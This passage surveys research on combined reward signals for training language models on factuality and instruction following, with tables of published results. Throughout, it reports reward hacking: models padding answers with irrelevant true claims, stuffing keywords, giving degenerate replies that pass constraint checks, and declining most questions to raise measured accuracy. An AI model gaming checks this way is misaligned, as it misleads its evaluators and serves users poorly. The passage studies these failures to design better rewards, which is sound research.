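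Precision measures correctness, with the retrieved evidence as the reference, but it doesn't measure what the answer leaves out. VeriScore adds a rough measure of recall, min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims in the answer and K is the number a good answer should contain. Evaluators usually set K to the median number of claims in a set of answers. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall, so an answer scores well only if both are high.

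### Precision alone rewards saying little

Suppose a model can make five claims about a person that are each 95% likely to be right, and 20 more that are each 60% likely. If it writes all 25, about 17 will be correct, for an expected precision of 67%. If it writes only the first five, its expected precision is 95%. Writing just one of those five also gives 95%, so a reward for precision alone gives the model no reason to include the other four.

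Some stricter rewards are given only if the evidence supports every claim. If each claim is 95% likely to be supported, independently of the others, a one-claim answer gets this reward 95% of the time, a five-claim answer 77% and a ten-claim answer 60%.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a reward of this kind. In early runs with one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the answers became much shorter within a few steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short answers. The average number of claims per answer still fell from 19.4 to 8.6. The share of answers with no unsupported claims rose from 21% to 51%, but the answers covered 16% of the points on a checklist for each question, down from 36%.

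### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent this. Their method, first released in August 2025, gives an answer

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each extra supported claim worth less than the one before. In the third, J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a baseline answer and 0 otherwise. The model before training both writes the baseline answer and acts as the judge. It sees no evidence when judging, so this term is the reference-free quality score. Answers in the wrong format get a reward of −1.

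Chen and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. One correct claim earns 0.5, ten earn 0.91 and fifty earn 0.98. Adding a claim raises the expected value of this term only if the claim's chance of being right is higher than the current S/(T + 1). In the earlier example, one fact would earn 0.48 on average, all five 0.79, and all 25 claims 0.64. The model would do best to write only the five facts it is fairly sure of.

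The reward includes a relevance term because true claims can be off topic. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney and then writing at length about immigration law. The table shows scores for three possible answers to that question, based on invented claim counts and judge preferences.

| Answer | Supported claims | S/(T + 1) | Judge prefers it to the baseline | Reward, λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | Reward, λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 |
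|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three safe facts | 3 of 3 | 0.75 | No | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Detailed biography | 15 of 20 | 0.71 | Yes | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| Mostly immigration law | 29 of 30 | 0.94 | No | 0.94 | 1.28 |

The reward ranks the detailed biography above the three safe facts, as intended. But the answer about immigration law scores highest with both sets of weights, because general statements are easy to get right and failing the relevance test lowers the reward by only 0.1. With λ = 0, μ would have to be above 0.22 for the biography to score highest.

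### The published gains

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. They first had it imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each of about 3,000 questions. They then trained it with Dr. GRPO on about 4,000 more questions, sampling four answers per question and scoring each with the combined reward. VeriScore normally takes two minutes per answer, too slow for this second stage, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

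The next table gives averages over six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. The runs differ only in the weights λ on detail and μ on relevance.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
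| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main model was trained on precision and relevance, with no weight on detail. It made half as many unsupported claims as the original model, and more supported ones. Almost half of the gain in precision came from the first stage of training, which raised precision to 55.9%.

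Adding the relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with the precision reward alone, but raised the win rate by 10.9 points. The quality term therefore kept the answers useful, and some of the lost precision may have mattered little. The model with the highest precision, 74.5%, had the lowest win rate, and Chen and colleagues found that it padded its answers with general facts that were less relevant to the question.

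The precision reward on its own also made answers more detailed, which seems to contradict the worry that it would favor short answers. One likely reason is the 1 in the reward's denominator. Another is that the first stage of training had cut the average answer to 17.5 supported claims, which left room for more.

The effect of the small detail weight is harder to explain. At λ = 0.01, going from 20 to 40 supported claims adds less than 0.007 to the reward, yet the average number of supported claims rose from 30.0 to 38.3 when the reward had no relevance term. The paper gives one result per setting, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

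No people checked the answers, and VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final measure of precision. Chen and colleagues used a different language model for each, which reduces the risk that the trained model merely learned one judge's biases. But a weakness in VeriScore itself, such as giving credit for irrelevant claims, would inflate both the reward and the measured precision.

### A smaller reproduction found almost no gain

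In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues reproduced this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others. FLAME and FactAlign train a model on answers generated beforehand, favouring those whose claims have more support. KnowRL and FAITH use rewards designed for short questions with an answer key, and both give credit for declining to answer in some cases.

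They first followed each paper's own set-up and could not fully reproduce any of the five results. With KnowRL's released model, accuracy on 500 short questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published improvement. That gain is misleading because the measure excludes questions the model declines to answer, and the share it declined rose from 10% to 93%. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

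Amatya and colleagues then compared the methods directly by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one and scoring the results with VeriScore. In the "relevant" columns, a supported claim counts only if a language model also judges it relevant to the question. Alpaca-Fact is a set of general factual requests.

| Model | Claims per biography | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography precision, relevant | Alpaca-Fact precision | Alpaca-Fact precision, relevant |
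|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

FAITH has the highest biography precision because its biographies are about three words long. Among the methods that produced full answers, the only statistically significant improvement was FactGRPO's increase in biography F1@20, from 0.325 for the untrained model to 0.342, when only relevant claims were counted. This gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues changed K from 20 to 23.

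The FactGRPO run was much smaller than the original, with 400 training steps instead of about 3,700. It trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. Amatya and colleagues ran each method only once for the comparison. They left the relevance term out of their first FactGRPO run by mistake. The table shows a second run with the full reward, which gave similar results.

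In the first run, the average reward rose only from 0.704 over the first 80 steps to 0.718 over the last 80. Because the model barely learned to earn more reward, the experiment can't show whether learning to do so makes a model more accurate. It does show that a developer shouldn't expect much from a short, cheap version of the method.

The small number of reinforcement learning steps doesn't explain everything. In the original paper, the first stage alone raised precision from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies and from 60.2% to 70.1% on Alpaca-Fact. Amatya and colleagues trained on the data that Chen and colleagues released for this stage, but precision barely changed, going from 35.1% to 35.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 61.6% on Alpaca-Fact. The use of adapters or differences in scoring might be responsible. The first stage also seems to have caused FactGRPO's worst result, a fall from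 41.6% to 23.1% on TruthfulQA, a test of short answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, because the model had already dropped to 23.6% before reinforcement learning began.

Results from a third team are more favourable to the method, at least on the same base model. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, used a VeriScore reward based on Chen and colleagues' work as a baseline for their own method. They report F1, averaged over five tests:

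| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 |

On biographies, Llama's F1 rose by 6.8 points, while FactGRPO's rose by 1.3 points in the reproduction. The two teams used different questions and scoring details, but the gap suggests that the original gain was at least partly real for Llama. The Qwen3 models may have had less to gain because they already reason before they answer, whereas Llama needed an extra stage of training to do so.

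### True claims that don't answer the question

Amatya and colleagues found that 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant. For example, when asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model from their first run wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. VeriScore found support for nearly all of these claims, so the precision term was 0.93. An on-topic biography with a typical precision of 0.35 would earn a reward of about 0.45 even if it won the relevance comparison.

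Across FactGRPO's biographies, the average reward rose with the number of irrelevant supported claims, partly because every supported claim increases S, even if it is irrelevant. The relevance term should offset this increase but is too small. The judge preferred the trained model's answer about a third of the time, so the term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3. The relevance term's influence also depends on how much J varies between answers to the same question.

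Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their results don't show that training caused it. Among the methods that wrote full answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained such claims, which puts FactGRPO at the low end. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.1 supported claims per biography from FactGRPO's output and 1.4 from the untrained model's. FactGRPO's reward also barely rose, so the model had probably not learned to exploit it. The original paper has better evidence of hacking, because training without the relevance term pushed the win rate below 50%.

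A larger μ might help, but changing what S counts would be more direct. If a claim earned credit only when it was both supported and relevant, the Diego Suarez answer would score close to zero on precision. This would gate each claim instead of the whole answer. It would also require a reliable judge of relevance, which seems hard to get, judging by Amatya and colleagues' checks.

### Changing the evidence changes the score

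VeriScore treats a true claim as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it. To see how much this matters, Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%.

The evidence source also changed the ranking. FactGRPO was slightly less precise than the untrained model when judged with web evidence, but significantly more precise when judged with Wikipedia evidence. An evaluator who had used only Wikipedia would have concluded that the method worked, at least on biographies.

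Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for the methods that wrote full answers. Changing K can move F1@K by more than 0.1 even if the answers stay the same. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, the two lists of claims were identical less than half the time.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims themselves, without seeing the automatic labels. They chose equal numbers from each model and a balanced mix of supported and unsupported, relevant and irrelevant claims. These are the results for claims on which the two people agreed:

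| Automatic label | How often the two people confirmed it |
|---|---|
| Supported | 97% |
| Unsupported | 65% |
| Relevant | 99% |
| Irrelevant | 55% |

VeriScore therefore tends to understate precision. If these rates held for all claims, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57%. This estimate is rough, because the sample was small and the two people agreed on whether a claim was supported only 78% of the time. Still, the correction is about as large as the published gain on biographies, from 25.9% to 47.1%. The error matters less when comparing models, because it affects all of them, unless training changes how easy their claims are to verify. A model could raise its measured precision by stating facts that are easier to confirm in a search, even if they were no more likely to be true.

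The relevance filter is also too strict. The two people judged almost half of the claims it marked irrelevant to be relevant, even though they had agreed to choose "irrelevant" when unsure. So the true share of biographies with irrelevant supported claims is probably below 36%, and the filtered precision figures are probably too low.

### Adding a checklist of facts

A relevance judge can penalise an answer for drifting off topic, but its verdict doesn't identify which facts are missing. Some newer rewards use a checklist for this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built one from facts that the model already knows. They call the method dual-fact alignment because it combines the checklist with a second check on the truth of every claim. The preparation has four steps:

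1. Sample eight answers to each question from the untrained model.
2. Split them into claims and check each claim against Wikipedia.
3. Make a checklist from the supported claims, leaving out duplicates and minor details. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this gave about 11 facts per question.
4. Train a *truthfulness model* on the supported and refuted claims, so that it can estimate from memory whether a new claim is true.

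During training, a judge marks each fact on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing. Recall is the share of all the facts that are consistent. Precision is the share that are consistent among those the answer addresses. The full reward is

κ × recall + γ × precision + μ × truthfulness + 0.1 × preference

plus penalties for excessive length and bad formatting, where κ, γ and μ add up to 1. The truthfulness score is the average over all claims in the answer, including those not on the checklist. The preference score comes from a small reward model trained on human preferences. Neither score uses a reference while the model is training, so only the checklist supplies a correctness term in the strict sense. Avoiding searches made the factual checks about five times faster than FActScore or VeriScore.

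Li and colleagues varied the three factual weights while training Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki and Factory are tests of long factual answers. Recall on LongWiki is min(S/32, 1). The win rate is against the untrained model and is based on GPT-4.1's rankings of the answers for factual accuracy and completeness.

| Factual weights (κ, γ, μ) | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Factory win rate |
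|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 81.5% |
| Both (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only (0, 0, 1) | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 15.3% |

Training with the truthfulness reward alone gave the most precise answers but almost halved recall, as one would expect from a reward for precision. Training with both truthfulness and the checklist raised precision by 12 points over the untrained model and slightly increased recall. The method can only make a model more reliable at stating facts it has already learned, which Li and colleagues present as a deliberate choice.

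All three trained versions had the preference term in their reward, so the table doesn't show whether it helped. It wasn't enough to keep answers useful when truthfulness was the only factual reward, since that model lost to the untrained one about 85% of the time on Factory.

The preference term may also have more influence than its weight of 0.1 suggests. During training with both factual checks, the preference score rose from about 0.1 to 0.8, recall from 0.4 to 0.75, precision from 0.88 to 0.98 and truthfulness from 0.85 to 0.95. If these are unweighted scores, the preference term accounts for about 30% of the four terms' combined increase after weighting.

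In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the preference term with a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions. LongWiki precision rose from 54.8% to 58.0% and recall from 54.8% to 70.8%. So the factual checks can work without a preference score, at least for a model that already writes good answers. The experiment also changed the starting model and the penalty, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the preference term.

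### More facts at a similar accuracy

Wang and colleagues compared rewards with and without a relevance score, keeping the rest of the set-up the same. The *support* score is 1 if an answer has no unsupported claims and 0 otherwise. The *checklist* score measures how many points an answer covers from lists of required and optional points, written mostly by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The *relevance* score is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

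The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document. All figures are averages over two judges. The last column is a rough estimate of accuracy per claim, calculated from the paper's figures for the share of fully supported answers and the average number of claims. It assumes that every answer has that average number of claims and that errors are independent.

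| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | Implied accuracy per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44% | 60% | 9.5 | 91.7% |
| Support only | 81% | 43% | 4.6 | 95.6% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 71% | 55% | 8.9 | 96.2% |
| Support and checklist | 61% | 72% | 13.8 | 96.5% |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 58% | 75% | 15.4 | 96.5% |
| Checklist only | 25% | 85% | 28.4 | 95.2% |

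Accuracy per claim is about the same for all the rewards that include support. The combined rewards mainly changed how much the model wrote, and the versions with a checklist covered far more of what the question asked for. The support reward alone produced a much higher share of fully supported answers than any combination, but it also halved the length of the answers, and a short answer has fewer chances to contain an error.

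For LongFact, where the model answers from memory, the same calculation gives about 93% before training and about 95% after training with each of the rewards, including the one that ignores support. Errors in real answers tend to cluster, so the calculation probably overstates the accuracy of the longest answers.

The third row adapts Chen and colleagues' reward by replacing smoothed precision with the all-or-nothing support score. This removes the protection against short answers that the 1 in the denominator provides, so it isn't a fair test of the original. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this version did worse than rewarding support alone on both support and coverage in FACTS Grounding.

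Adding relevance to support and the checklist had mixed effects. Averaged over four tests, the share of fully supported answers rose from 26% to 27% for Qwen but fell from 50% to 38% for DeepSeek, while coverage rose by 2 points for Qwen and 0.4 points for DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues also cut the checklist's weight from 0.5 to 0.4 to fit the relevance score in, so these changes may not be due to relevance alone. For a developer who wants accurate and complete answers, the results favour building a good checklist before adding a general quality score.

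## Do combined rewards work for instruction following and open-ended writing?

Combined rewards can work for both, but they have drawbacks. When a program can check whether an answer follows the instructions, adding a quality score keeps answers useful, but the model learns to follow fewer instructions than it would if the program's check were its only reward. In open-ended writing, rewards that use a reference answer have mostly beaten rewards that don't. However, most of the evidence on writing comes from using a language model to judge which answer is better, and one model learned to win such comparisons by refusing to do the task.

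### Passing the check with a poor answer

People often attach conditions, or *constraints*, to a request, such as a word limit or a keyword to include, and a short program can check many of them. IFEval, a widely used test, has 25 types of constraint. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models had overfitted to these, and built a harder test, IFBench, with 58 new constraints, such as writing two statements for every question. In a combined reward, the constraint check replaces the correctness score, but it compares the answer with the user's instructions instead of a known answer. A pass doesn't mean that the answer is right, or that the request has a right answer.

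In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave recent models IFBench requests with and without the constraints. Three strong judge models rated how well each reply answered the request itself, from 1 to 10. One request called for an explanation containing exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the constraint check but was rated 2.00. Without the constraint, its explanation was rated 9.33. The models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers.

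Some constraints unavoidably lower the quality of a response. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, and no such summary will read well. But a model can meet other constraints without losing quality, such as using exactly five numbers in an explanation.

The problem gets worse when the constraint check becomes a training reward. Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open chat model, with that check as the only reward. One prompt asked for the discount that would maximise a flower shop's profit, and required at least 972 words and several specified keywords. The trained model filled its reply with repetitions of the keywords.

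### A bonus for answers that clear a quality bar

To discourage such replies, Pyatkin and colleagues added a score S from a general reward model, which sees no reference. If V is the reward from the constraint check, the combined reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the average score this reward model gives. Quality counts only after the answer passes the check, so the rule acts as a gate. If a prompt has one constraint worth 1 point, an answer that fails earns 0, a poor answer that passes earns 0.5 and a good answer that passes earns 2. An answer that passes by stuffing in keywords still earns more than one that fails, but much less than a good answer.

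When a prompt has several constraints, the balance between correctness and quality depends on how V counts them. Pyatkin and colleagues add up a reward for each constraint. If V were instead the share of constraints met, a well-written answer that meets only one of five constraints would get a reward of 1.2, more than the 0.5 for a badly written answer that meets all five.

The first two tests in this table measure how well answers satisfy constraints. AlpacaEval 2 measures the percentage of prompts on which a language model prefers the tested model's answer over GPT-4's.

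| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint check only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| With the threshold bonus | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The bonus recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but lost about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues call the result "slightly lower" on instruction following, which understates the drop. *IFDecorator* (2025) argues that mixing in a reward model's score just trades one ability for the other. It proposes checking whether an answer fulfils the intent of the request and setting trip wires to detect reward hacking.

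These numbers fit that objection, but the runs differed in more than the bonus. The run with the bonus stopped after 1,100 steps and sampled 8 answers per prompt, whereas the other runs typically lasted about 2,000 steps and sampled 16. Some of the lost IFBench points may also have been worth little, because a reply made of repeated keywords counts as a success on that test.

### A separate bar for each prompt

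A reward model's scores have no fixed scale, so a 7 may not mean the same thing for two different prompts. A fixed threshold could therefore be trivial to meet for one prompt and out of reach for another.

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, set a separate threshold for each prompt. They work at T-Tech, where a shared language model serves more than 200 internal applications, mostly in Russian. When they trained with constraint checks alone, the reward rose while answers became much shorter. In one case, the instructions required an acrostic of "EXAMPLE", and the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five people do. The model wrote the seven letters, one per line, and stopped.

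They kept the formula with +1 and −0.5 but replaced the 7 with a baseline for each prompt. In the best version, the baseline was the average reward-model score of eight answers to the prompt written by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The table shows the share of constraints met on ruIFEval, a Russian version of IFEval. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Constraints met |
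|---|---|
| Original model | 78.6% |
| After training on example answers | 76.5% |
| DPO | 75.0% |
| Constraint check with a length penalty | 79.4% |
| Constraint check with a penalty from a language model judge | 76.4% |
| Bar from the reference answer | 79.1% |
| Bar from the model's own earlier answers | 79.3% |
| Bar from Qwen3-235B's answers | 80.2% |

Scores for the three bars differ by about a point, with one result each, so the choice among them may not matter much. A simple length penalty did about as well as two of them. The table also has no row for the constraint check alone or for the fixed bar, so it can't show that a prompt-specific bar is better than a fixed one. Because ruIFEval measures only constraint satisfaction, the acrostic reply could count as a success there.

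Results for the 32-billion-parameter version are more informative about quality. After training with the prompt-specific bar, constraint satisfaction rose from 78.7% to 82.7%, and the score on a Russian preference test rose from 92.5 to 94.9. The score on the company's own test, which mixes reference-based grading with preferences, fell from 66.0 to 64.3. These results show that the model did not collapse into empty answers. How much the bar contributed is unknown because there was no run without it.

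Tsymboi and colleagues also trained separate models for constraints, general quality and tool use, then merged their weights. The merged model met 79.9% of constraints, against 77.0% for a model trained on all three rewards together, with similar results on the preference test. Joint training roughly matched the merged model when it started from the general-quality model and used 1.7 times the training budget.

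### CALIF: a quality signal without a judge

Yoon and colleagues replace the quality judge with a calculation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer, given a request and a constraint, is proportional to

p(constraint met | answer, request) × p(answer | request)

The constraint check stands in for the first factor. The second is the probability that a model would write this answer if it saw only the request, and "No. 0 1 2 3 4" is a very unlikely explanation of anything. Their method, CALIF, uses the second factor as follows:

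1. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraint and once without.
2. The original model then calculates the average log-probability per token of both answers, given the request alone. Call these ℓ₀ for the constrained answer and ℓ₁ for the unconstrained one.
3. During training, it calculates the same quantity, ℓ, for each new answer.
4. If ℓ is below ℓ₀, the reward is V, the share of constraints met. If ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, the reward is V + 0.1, provided V is above 0. If ℓ is above ℓ₁, the reward is 0.

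The lower limit withholds the bonus from answers that fit the request less well than the original model's did. The upper limit is there because a model can easily get high probability without writing a good answer. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded probability directly, the model wrote long, repetitive answers, since repeated text is very predictable. The table shows this variation and others for Qwen3-1.7B, with constraint satisfaction on IFBench in the first results column and a quality rating from GPT-5.6 Sol in the second.

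| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality, 1 to 10 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint check only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Check plus probability | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

The bonus of 0.1 has a large effect despite its small size. Yoon and colleagues varied it from 0.001 to 1, and quality held up at every value. This is probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which cancels the size of the bonus in any group where rewards differ only by the bonus.

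Averaged over five model set-ups, training with the constraint check alone raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0 to 44.9 but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF kept quality at 4.59 but raised constraint satisfaction only to 34.6, less than half the gain. The threshold bonus involved a similar trade-off. On three broader instruction-following tests, which mostly measure constraint satisfaction, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the constraint check alone beat them in 14.

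Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with bonuses from a judge, which was either the original model or a stronger one, Qwen3-30B. An answer that met at least one constraint earned an extra 0.1 if its rating was above that judge's average.

| Model | Source of the bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 |
| | Original model as judge | 28.1 | 4.64 |
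| | Stronger judge | 26.9 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | CALIF | 43.3 | 4.95 |
| | Original model as judge | 39.3 | 5.23 |
| | Stronger judge | 41.0 | 5.32 |

CALIF came first on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu and 7 of 11 for Qwen when nine further measures from the broader tests are included. The judge bonuses scored higher than CALIF on quality in three of the four comparisons, but they had an advantage on quality because the judges used the same rating instructions as the final evaluation.

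CALIF had its own advantage because its limits are specific to each prompt, while the judge bonus used one threshold for all prompts. The experiment therefore changed two things at once, and CALIF has not yet been compared with a judge bonus that uses prompt-specific thresholds, like T-Tech's. Its clearest benefit is that it saves compute, since it needs no judge model, only one extra pass through a model that GRPO training usually keeps in memory anyway.

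Neither kind of bonus checks facts against a reference. The judge is told to consider accuracy, but it can rely only on its own knowledge. CALIF relies on the original model's probabilities, so if that model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, such as that triphosgene boils at 106 °C, CALIF can reward it.

### Turning a reference answer into small checks

An essay or a piece of advice may have no constraint to check and no single right answer, but developers can often get a good example answer to use as a reference. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLVRR, a method that turns such references into rules a program can apply.

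The content score starts with a language model that lists the key points a good answer must cover. For each point, it picks out keywords from the reference, which make up about 15% of the text in total. During training, a program finds these keywords in the new answer and compares their sequence with the sequence in the reference. The score for a key point is

length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer sequence

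and the content score is the average over the key points. With three references per prompt, each key point keeps its best match.

Suppose a key point about triphosgene has the keywords "white solid", "phosgene" and "heat", in that order. An answer that uses each once in the same order scores 1. One that puts "phosgene" first scores 2/3. One that repeats the whole list scores 3/6, so repeating keywords lowers the score. But the score measures overlap with the reference, which is only a rough guide to correctness. An answer that falsely says this white solid never gives off phosgene under heat would also score 1.

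For style, the language model writes small Python functions that check properties of the reference, such as its length and formatting, and gives each a weight. The reward is the plain average of the content and style scores. Because the style checks also come from the reference, RLVRR has no reference-free quality score and is only partly a hybrid.

Jiang and colleagues used GRPO to train several Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 prompts. The table covers the 3-billion-parameter base model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure preference, while IFEval and FollowBench measure constraint satisfaction. The average also includes MT-Bench, another preference test, but its scores only go up to 10, so it hardly affects the average.

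| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | FollowBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.8 | 6.5 | 22.0 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Reward model | 22.4 | 33.7 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 28.8 |
| RLVRR | 23.7 | 35.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 | 31.1 |
| RLVRR without style | 19.6 | 28.5 | 36.6 | 50.1 | 28.3 |
| RLVRR without content | 9.6 | 10.2 | 28.6 | 35.5 | 18.1 |
| Counting keywords, ignoring order | 10.3 | 8.5 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 17.8 |
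| Keywords chosen at random | 19.0 | 32.4 | 32.9 | 43.7 | 27.0 |

Combining the content and style scores worked better than using either alone. The style score mainly affected preference and made little difference to constraint satisfaction. When the content score simply counted how many keywords appeared, the model wrote very long answers to include more of them and did no better than with no content score. Random keywords worked fairly well, so much of the benefit seems to come from any resemblance to a good answer.

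For three of the four Qwen models, RLVRR's lead over the reward model was larger on the constraint tests than on the preference tests. The paper says that RLVRR substantially outperforms training a model to imitate ten times as many example answers, but the lead was only 0.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Jiang and colleagues also measured correctness on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code that have answer keys. The small model averaged 65.7% before training, 69.0% after training with the reward model and 70.0% after training with RLVRR. In another run, half the training prompts were maths problems scored by a verifier and half were writing tasks scored by RLVRR. The resulting model solved 51.9% of maths problems, the same as a model trained on maths alone, and averaged 30.7 on the five writing and instruction tests, compared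 with 22.6 for the maths-only model. When the reward model scored the writing tasks instead, the model solved 50.4% of maths problems and averaged 28.2 on the writing and instruction tests.

The paper never adds the reward model's score to the content score, though that experiment would be the most relevant to hybrid judges. It therefore doesn't show whether a reference-free judge would improve on the style checks.

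### Self-judging with and without a reference

A program that matches keywords can't recognise a good answer that makes different points, but a language model might if it can read the reference while judging. Shi and colleagues found that their judges agreed with people more often when they had a reference, and also used these grounded judges for training. This isolates the effect of the reference well, but it isn't a hybrid either, because a grounded judge gives a single verdict.

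The experiment first trained two models to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions. Each model then wrote five new answers per instruction and compared all ten pairs itself, with or without DeepSeek's answer as a reference. The best and worst answers became a training pair for DPO. Both tests in the table measure preference.

| Judge used for DPO | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
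|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| The model itself, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model itself, with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Including a reference in the judge's prompt improved self-judging by 2.3 to 5.6 points, enough to match a trained reward model, though the smallest gain is within the margin of error. Self-judging without a reference in the prompt already produced most of the improvement over imitation, but both versions had learned from the references in the first stage. Simple word overlap with the reference did much worse than a judge that was shown the reference, at least on AlpacaEval.

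The gains were substantial for coding and maths in both models, but smaller for Qwen on creative tasks. This makes sense because you can use a reference to check whether a calculation is right, but not to decide which of two poems is better.

The advantage remained with weaker references from GPT-4o-mini. For Llama, these references added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard gain was surprisingly far larger than the gain from better references, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

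### Training against judges that see no reference

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that training on a quality score alone can go badly wrong. They treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They then trained three chat models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using only these judges' scores as the reward. No judge saw a reference, and the evaluation measured preference.

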